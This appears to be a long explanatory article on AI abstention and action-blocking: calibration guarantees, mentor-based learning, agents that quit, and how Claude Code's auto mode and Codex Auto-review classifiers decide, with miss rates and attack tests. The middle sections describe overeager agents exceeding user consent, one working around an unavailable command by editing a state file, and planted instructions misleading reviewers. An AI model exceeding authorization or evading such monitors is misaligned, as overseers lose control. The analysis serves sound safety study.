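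The guarantee holds even when the language model is poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios.

The guarantee is an average over scenarios, so, like an overall error rate, it can hold even when the classifier misses harmful actions. Calibrating on dangerous examples alone fixes this. With 52 of them, the classifier could permit an action only if it rates the action less dangerous than all 52. A new dangerous action from the same source has a 1 in 53 chance of being rated lower still, so the lowest miss rate the classifier can guarantee is about 1.9%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take 999 dangerous examples.

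### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. An unfamiliar input breaks that assumption. If a robot calibrated in kitchens moves to a workshop, its language model may be 95% confident in the wrong tool. Only one option then passes the cutoff, so the robot acts without asking.

Chow's rule fails in the same way if the probability is wrong. In the example with three costs, the classifier starts asking the reviewer at a probability of 0.005. A network that drifts towards a constant guess of 0.0005 on unfamiliar inputs stays far below that threshold, so it would permit a script that nobody has ever seen without asking the reviewer.

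One reply is to correct for the change. Suppose 360 of the 400 calibration scenarios come from tidy kitchens and 40 from cluttered ones, and the robot leaves out the right option in 10% of the tidy cases and 60% of the cluttered ones. Its overall failure rate is the guaranteed 15%. If half of the kitchens in its next job are cluttered, the rate rises to 35%. To restore the guarantee, the designer first weights each calibration case by how common its kind will be divided by how common it was. Each cluttered case then counts for 5 and each tidy one for about 0.56, which gives the two kinds equal total weight. The designer then lowers the cutoff until the weighted failure rate is back at 15%, which makes the robot ask more often.

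Reweighting works only if the designer knows how the mix of inputs has changed and the right answer for a given scene stays the same. The calibration set also has to include every kind of case the robot will meet. If it contains no workshops, there are no workshop examples to weight more heavily. Reweighting can therefore correct for inputs that have become more common, but not for inputs that are entirely new.

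### Asking a mentor about anything unfamiliar

A classifier can instead abstain and ask a reviewer whenever an input is unlike those the reviewer has already judged. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is enough to prevent irreparable harm. In each round, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

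Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the agent asks about a shrinking share of inputs, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. For example, the inputs might be numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, where the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at the midpoint. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

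The result changes if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, as measured by the Littlestone or VC dimension (two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a set of policies can reproduce). The agent then runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes actions and occasionally asks the mentor at random times to check its proposals. Before acting on a proposal, the agent finds the most similar input for which the mentor chose that same action. If that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking about distant inputs keeps each mistake small. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

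This guarantee doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones. With a low enough Littlestone dimension, an adversary could even choose the inputs. It rests on a different assumption, local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input must be almost as safe for a similar input. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe on input *x*, and π(*x*) is the mentor's action, then

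|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*).

Like SafeOpt, this agent needs a limit on how fast safety can change, but it doesn't need the value of *L*. It does need a measure of distance that reflects danger, which is hard to find for shell commands because `rm -r logs/*` and `rm -r logs *` look almost identical but differ greatly in danger. The mentor must also be almost always safe and always available, including when a coding agent gets stuck overnight. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no such mentor.

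An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment that never resets. An agent can't reliably do this without help, because if one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, it can't tell which is which. With a mentor, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also relies on a mentor, but it needs probabilities for a large collection of world-models, while this agent only needs to compare distances.

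The guarantee that questions become rarer is weak in practice. In the 2025 paper, the limit on the number of questions over *T* rounds grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe an input. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten, which is more than one question every two rounds. Describing a shell command and its surroundings would take far more than ten features. These are worst-case limits, so a real system might ask much less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

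### Letting agents quit

A task can start out clear and become doubtful several steps later, so an agent has to keep reconsidering whether to go on. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply Chow's idea to this problem. As a language model writes out its reasoning, their method estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, and stops the model when that probability falls below the value of the fallback. Phi-3 answered 16% of a set of hard maths problems correctly. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. Stopping partway is riskier for an agent than for a model solving maths problems, because an agent that quits after moving half of a company's files may leave a mess.

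Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether tool-using agents become safer if they may quit. They ran 12 language models through 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. The scenarios involve bank accounts, medical records, door locks and other things where mistakes are serious. The user means no harm but leaves out something important, and the simulated tools respond in ways that make a mistake more likely.

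Each model worked with three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting. Another allowed the agent to quit at any time. The strictest required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely, unless it could first take a safe step to find out more. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary instructions, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. With permission to quit, it noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the strict instructions, it stopped and asked the user which address to use.

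Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The strict instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results under the strict instructions varied widely between models.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Scenarios in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
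| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, which is still a good trade-off. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and lost almost no helpfulness, but its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so it was mostly quitting tasks it would have done badly.

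The scoring favours quitting, because an agent that makes no risky tool calls gets full marks for safety. The experiment also ends when the agent quits, so it doesn't measure how long a user would take to reply or whether the agent would then finish the job. Bonagiri and colleagues tested incomplete instructions, which an agent can notice by reading them, rather than unfamiliar tools or scripts. Every scenario contained a hidden risk, so the results don't show how often agents quit needlessly. An agent that quits whenever it can't rule out bad consequences could stop on many harmless commands, since hardly any command that changes a file is certain to be safe.

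## How Claude Code and Codex decide which actions to block

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, combine all three answers. Each can work for hours without a person approving every command, because a second model does most of the approving. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team plan customers, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. Codex's version, Auto-review, came out in April 2026.

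### What auto mode permits without a check

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately permits tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text. It also permits edits to files inside the project and any commands the user has approved in advance. Everything else goes to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project.

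Both permissions follow the default-to-unsafe rule because each rests on a reason to think the action is safe. A text search is harmless whatever it searches for. An edit can do damage, but Anthropic permits it because the user can review it later through version control. This reasoning depends on being able to recover, like the Mars rover's need for a safe way back. But version control can't restore a file it doesn't track, and a change to a settings file may take effect before anyone reviews it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier does check edits to protected paths, such as Claude Code's own settings and the folder that stores the project's history.

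### What the classifier knows about a command

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes nearly all the output from the agent's tools, because that output, such as a web page, could contain an attacker's instructions.

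When Anthropic put the explanations and tool results back into the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user would approve. When given only the agent's actions and no user messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier receives the agent's actions but not what the agent reads, which matters for unfamiliar scripts. If the agent wrote `./tools/prune.sh` during the session, the classifier has the script's text and can evaluate what it does. If the script came with the project, the classifier gets only its name, the `--deep` flag and the user's request to tidy up, so it has to guess what the script does, even if the agent has read it.

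Claude Code fetches missing evidence before some commands. If a command such as `git reset --hard` could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any. This helps when the danger is clear from the text of the command, but with `prune.sh` it isn't.

### Rules about hazards and rules about consent

The classifier's instructions center on a hazard-flagging rule. The list of hazards had more than twenty entries when Anthropic first described it, and the current documentation lists about 45 kinds of blocked action. These include deploying to production, printing a live password into the session and disabling a security test. Some are very specific, such as deleting files from a shared temporary folder with a wildcard instead of by name. Ranum would have predicted this growth, although most entries are specific cases of the original four groups.

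Anthropic divides the rules into hard and soft ones. Nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a hard rule, and the built-in hard rule forbids leaking data. A soft rule can be overridden by a listed exception, such as one for installing packages that the project's files already declare, or by the user describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" allows the agent to overwrite the shared history, but a request to clean up the project doesn't.

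This order reflects a rule that anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This is also a default-to-unsafe rule, but it requires evidence of what the user wanted rather than of what the action will do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked to cancel a job, but perhaps not that one, and it could have belonged to someone else.

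In the published order, consent lifts a block that another rule has imposed. An action that matches no rule doesn't seem to need consent, so the consent rule doesn't make the whole classifier treat actions as unsafe by default. Anthropic also says auto mode blocks anything that goes beyond the user's request, which may prevent some harms that aren't listed.

The classifier is stricter about destinations. It trusts the project folder and the online copies of the project that Claude Code knew about when the session began. It treats every other server or account as external until the user adds it to a list, so an unfamiliar server is suspect even if nobody has identified it as hostile.

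### A quick check and a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. First the model decides without reasoning whether to block the action, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it would permit the action, the action runs. If it would block the action, the model looks at the same information again, reasons in writing and gives a final answer. The first stage can therefore permit an action by itself, but instead of blocking one it abstains and passes the action to the second stage for review.

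| Part of auto mode | Position it follows |
|---|---|
| Permission for read-only tools and edits inside the project | Default-to-unsafe |
| List of trusted destinations | Default-to-unsafe: treats unlisted servers as external |
| Block rules | Hazard-flagging |
| Consent rule | Default-to-unsafe, for actions that match a block rule |
| Quick check that passes suspicious actions to a slower one | Abstention, with a model as reviewer |

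Anthropic tested both stages on the 10,000 ordinary calls and 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can release actions that the quick check flagged but can't stop any that the quick check permitted, so it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the quick check flags about 850, and the slower check then releases about 810. It also releases five or six of the 52 overeager actions.

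Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If there are 10 for every 10,000 harmless ones, the slower check prevents 810 false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. It is then worthwhile if a missed dangerous action is less harmful than about 780 false blocks. A false block usually means the agent has to retry once. To avoid 780 retries, many people would risk losing a branch that a colleague can restore, but few would risk a production database.

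The 17% is nine misses out of 52, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it is probably an average over repeated runs.) The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

### Why most of the misses are about consent

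In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous action, such as a forced upload or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as a standing permission.

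Consent is harder to judge than danger because it depends on the session. A forced upload carries much the same risk in every project, so a model can learn about it from many examples. But whether a user agreed to a particular upload depends on a few words, probably written without forced uploads in mind. Because consent is checked after danger and can lift a block, wrongly finding consent can allow an action that was correctly flagged as dangerous.

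Anthropic's choice of cases also affects the result. An overeager action by definition exceeds what the user authorized, so testing on such actions will mostly reveal errors about authorization. Testing on unfamiliar scripts with hidden effects would probably reveal many more failures to recognize danger. Although the finding is good evidence about overeager agents, it is therefore little evidence that the classifier can spot danger in code it has never seen.

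Anthropic tried to correct the consent errors by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests consent separately from danger by giving models the same operation in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorized. Of 24 linked pairs of test inputs, one model judged both inputs correctly in 4 pairs, another in 23 and a third in 20. Some models can evidently judge permission separately from danger, at least in written test cases.

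A test in *Ajar* (2026) shows how much weight auto mode gives the user's words. When an instruction to make particular calls was in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a session, auto mode blocked some of the calls. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode permitted every call. This is how the consent rule should work for soft rules. But a user who pastes in set-up instructions from a website without reading them may be consenting to everything they contain.

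An agent can also make it look as if the user has consented by delegating. When Claude Code gives part of a task to a second agent, Claude Code's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while it can still tell that the instruction came from an agent.

### Requests that leave the scope open

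In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where consent is hardest to judge. They wrote 128 prompts about running and maintaining software systems. Each had a clear goal but left open which things the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's verdict on each with a known right answer.

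Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never received. Among the 160 actions it checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These percentages fit a total of 142 dangerous actions, of which the classifier checked 91 and stopped 27. The other 51 were file edits that ran unchecked. Ji and colleagues emphasize these edits, and their clearest example is a set of clean-up tasks with a miss rate of 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent got the same result by editing the file that records the system's state. But the classifier's own errors account for more of the misses. If it had checked the edits too and missed the same share of them, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

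Ji and colleagues don't think their 81.0% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, and they are right, because a miss rate is an average over the dangerous actions the testers collected. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the actions that clearly exceed the user's request and 80% of those where the request is ambiguous. It would miss 17% overall if one dangerous action in ten were ambiguous, and 80% if all of them were. Anthropic's cases came from sessions where somebody noticed that the agent had gone too far, which favours clear cases, while Ji and colleagues made every prompt ambiguous on purpose. Ambiguity also helps explain why the false-block rate rose so far above 0.4%, since an authorized action is hard to recognize when the authorization is vague.

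Neither figure is the miss rate in everyday use. Estimating that rate would require knowing what share of real dangerous actions follow from ambiguous requests, which neither study measured. People can also disagree about what an ambiguous request permits, so a real user might have accepted some of the actions counted as misses in the 81.0%.

Since that test, Anthropic has switched auto mode's classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 by default and added rules and context. The new version may do better on ambiguous requests, but most edits inside the project still run unchecked. Wu and colleagues have since compared auto mode with an approver that looks at a command's effects, but they ran the classifier on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so their results don't show how well Anthropic's own version now performs.

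### Attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded and held back a separate set. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether an upload was going to a public or private repository.

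Apollo tested the new version on held-out attacks. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on the held-back attacks is the stronger evidence, because the 7% also covers attacks Anthropic had studied while making its changes. It suggests that more information about the situation helps a classifier catch attacks its designers haven't seen. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work.

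### Codex's boundary and its reviewer

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Whatever the sandbox allows runs without review. For anything else, the agent must request approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user.

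The sandbox is a default-to-unsafe rule about where an action can have effects. An unfamiliar command can run inside the sandbox without any evidence about the command, because the damage can't spread outside. This protects the rest of the computer but not the project. Codex would run `./tools/prune.sh --deep` in the project folder without review, even if the script deleted a year of work. The sandbox would stop the script, and the reviewer would get to consider it, only if the script needed something outside the sandbox, such as a list of folders from another computer. Auto mode would send the same script to its classifier before running it.

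*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the work is divided, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

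Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The proportions depend on the work and on how strictly the user configures the sandbox.

OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because the main agent's goal is to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat the boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run. Its instructions are to block leaks, irreversible damage, weakened security and similar hazards, but it may approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested. Like Anthropic's classifier, it therefore considers both whether an action is hazardous and whether the user has consented to it.

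The reviewer gets much more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it receives the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. For example, it could open an unfamiliar script before approving it, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But because the reviewer sees tool results, hostile text in them can reach it as well as the agent. Anthropic avoids this risk by removing tool results from its classifier's input. In OpenAI's own tests, attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, though Trębacz and colleagues don't say how.

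### How well Auto-review performs

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from OpenAI's employees. The sample consisted of requests that users had approved, so the figure measures agreement with users rather than accuracy. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The figure does show that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users would approve.

The reviewer was tested on dangerous actions using synthetic cases. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Its 9.7% miss rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out how precise the figure is.

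Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of actions that followed from an attacker's planted instructions in attacks that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They explain that the reviewer mostly permitted the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The gap therefore partly reflects disagreement over which harms are bad enough to block.

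In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare the two products. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With these safeguards switched off, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

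Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objects to relying on any model to decide which actions to block. When auto mode came out in March 2026, he argued that such protections are unpredictable by nature and that he would rather have a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He pointed out that auto mode permits `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which installs the packages a project lists. If the list doesn't fix their versions and an attacker has taken over one of them, this familiar command installs the attacker's code. He noted that an attack of this kind had affected the LiteLLM package that same morning.

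Willison is right that a sandbox sets firmer limits, and OpenAI concedes that a reviewer like its own can't provide guarantees. But a sandbox can't distinguish uploads the user wants from ones they don't. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 of the 10,000 actions had to leave the sandbox to be useful, so a person or an automated reviewer had to judge them. Claude Code users can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running auto mode in combination with a sandbox.

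### Missing information and unfamiliar actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both use lists, and treat anything unlisted as unfamiliar. Neither describes a measure of unfamiliarity, such as a score for how much a command differs from those the classifier has handled before. OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy for its own staff that combines all three positions. It permits Codex to contact expected domains, blocks it from contacting forbidden ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

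Claude Code has one check that depends on whether an action is new. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside its working folders, Claude Code asks the user, who can permit such reads from then on. This works because "outside the working folders" has an exact meaning, whereas shell commands are too varied for a similar check.

The two systems also have to do something when the information they need is missing.

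| What is missing | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: the target of a forced deletion, because the command names it only through a variable with no known value | Blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the path or the user names it |
| Claude Code: whether a repository is public | Doesn't block an upload for that reason alone |
| Claude Code: a usable answer from the classifier | Blocks the action |
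| Codex: an answer from the reviewer before time runs out | Tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe |

Anthropic thus treats two kinds of missing information in opposite ways, perhaps because a block disrupts work more in one case than in the other. An agent blocked for not writing out a path can usually do so on its next attempt, which gives the classifier the evidence it lacked. Blocking every upload to a repository of unknown status would interrupt routine work much more often. The classifier instead checks the upload's content against its other rules.

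OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify whether an action may run after a timeout, and doesn't cover other errors. An action outside the sandbox needs approval, so it presumably stays blocked after a timeout. The message to the agent is still useful because it makes clear that a timeout isn't evidence of danger. An agent that mistook a timeout for a refusal might abandon a harmless approach.

Neither classifier can abstain when it is unsure about an action. Anthropic's can only block or permit, and OpenAI describes a reviewer that can only approve or refuse. Both systems send some kinds of action straight to the user, but their designers chose those kinds in advance. For example, when Claude Code runs in a terminal and recognizes a command to delete the user's home folder, it asks the user first and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Codex asks the user before it operates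 other applications on the computer. A person may also become involved after a block, if the agent asks for help or is blocked repeatedly.

Auto mode could abstain by asking the user whenever the quick check flags an action and the slower one releases it. More than half of the misses among Anthropic's 52 cases arose this way, and an attentive user could catch them. But Claude Code would also ask about roughly 810 of every 10,000 harmless calls, and auto mode exists largely to avoid such questions.

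## Whether a system can tell that an input is unfamiliar

A system can tell whether a server is unfamiliar by checking a list. Shell commands and pictures of terrain vary too much for that, so a system that blocks or abstains on unfamiliar ones needs a detector. The detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, mostly for image classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

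### What the detectors compute

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A neural network gives each possible answer *i* a raw score *f*ᵢ and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of answer *i* = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ).

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) flag an input if the highest probability the classifier gives to any class is low. This top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, but it can still be high. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. A top probability of 91% therefore doesn't by itself show that an input is familiar, and the detector has to compare it with what familiar inputs usually get.

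Converting raw scores into probabilities throws away their overall level. With two possible answers, raw scores of 10 and 4 give a top probability of 99.75%, and so do raw scores of 5 and −1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the level by computing an energy,

*E* = −log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ),

which is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs whose energy is high. In one real pair, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, energy cut the average share of unfamiliar images that got through from 51% to 33%.

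Other detectors measure distance. Before a network chooses an answer, it turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis score takes the average features μ of each known class and finds the smallest value of

(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ),

where *z* is the new input's features and Σ describes how much familiar features vary. Suppose they typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 10 in another. An input that is 5 units off in the first direction scores 25, while one that is 5 units off in the second scores only 0.25. A variant described in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest known example instead.

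A generative model seems to offer the most direct test, because it learns how probable each possible input is, and a detector can then flag the improbable ones. The terrain networks use a similar idea when they flag ground they reconstruct poorly.

### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about inputs far enough from its training data. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw scores are straight-line functions of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually keeps it in one region, where the gap between the top two raw scores almost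 always keeps growing. With two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives a top probability of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, even though the input is now further from the training data.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that outscores the known classes far from the training data. This guarantees lower confidence there, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones.

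Kang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, a drift towards a constant output. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of input. Hein and colleagues scale inputs up without limit, whereas pixel values have a maximum, and the unfamiliar images that Kang and colleagues used produced weaker signals inside the network. An unfamiliar input can thus make a network more or less confident, depending on how it differs from the training data, so a designer who can't predict that difference can't predict the effect on confidence.

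### When unfamiliar images look more likely

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per image, which means the model on average assigned a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

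The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. But a model trained on house numbers gave a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem arises particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data.

An outcome can be both likely and abnormal. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether the likelihood is typical of familiar data instead of whether it is high. The test caught the unfamiliar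 images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

### Detectors that measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector should establish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and that better scores won't solve this problem. Top probability and energy measure the classifier's confidence in which known label to assign, while feature distance measures whether the network represents the input in an unusual way. An unfamiliar input can get a normal result on both kinds of measure.

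In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network gave dogs and cats similar features because its training had never required it to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog image as more abnormal than a random image from the familiar classes only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A network can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may be unsure which label to choose. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on the network's uncertainty missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In a language test, a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar text, but the detectors missed over 90% of the examples from two other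 datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so the model's confidence there may have been justified. A detector that flagged every input from a new source would block many inputs that the classifier handles well.

Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies.

| Remedy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Combine confidence with feature distance | Helped on some datasets and networks but not consistently |
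| Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers | Improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10% |
| Measure how much uncertainty comes from a lack of training data | Became less useful as the amount of familiar data grew |
| Add an "anything else" class | Worked only for inputs similar to the outliers used in training |
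| Use larger networks and more data | Helped slowly, and over 5% error remained on a hard test even with the largest network |

An "anything else" class can fail on unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class. One network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

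Their claim that some of the error is irreducible is slightly too strong. They estimated this error by training a simple linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and counting the remaining mistakes. A more flexible classifier might separate some of those cases. But nobody has the unfamiliar examples in advance, and Li and colleagues found that the features that were best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset worked less well on others.

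### When detection can't be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper in which they proved that no training method can succeed in certain settings. The method receives *n* familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, then chooses a rule *h* from a fixed collection. If *R* is the expected loss on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable when

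average of [*R*(chosen rule) − *R*(best rule in the collection)] ≤ ε(*n*),

where ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The same ε(*n*) has to work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

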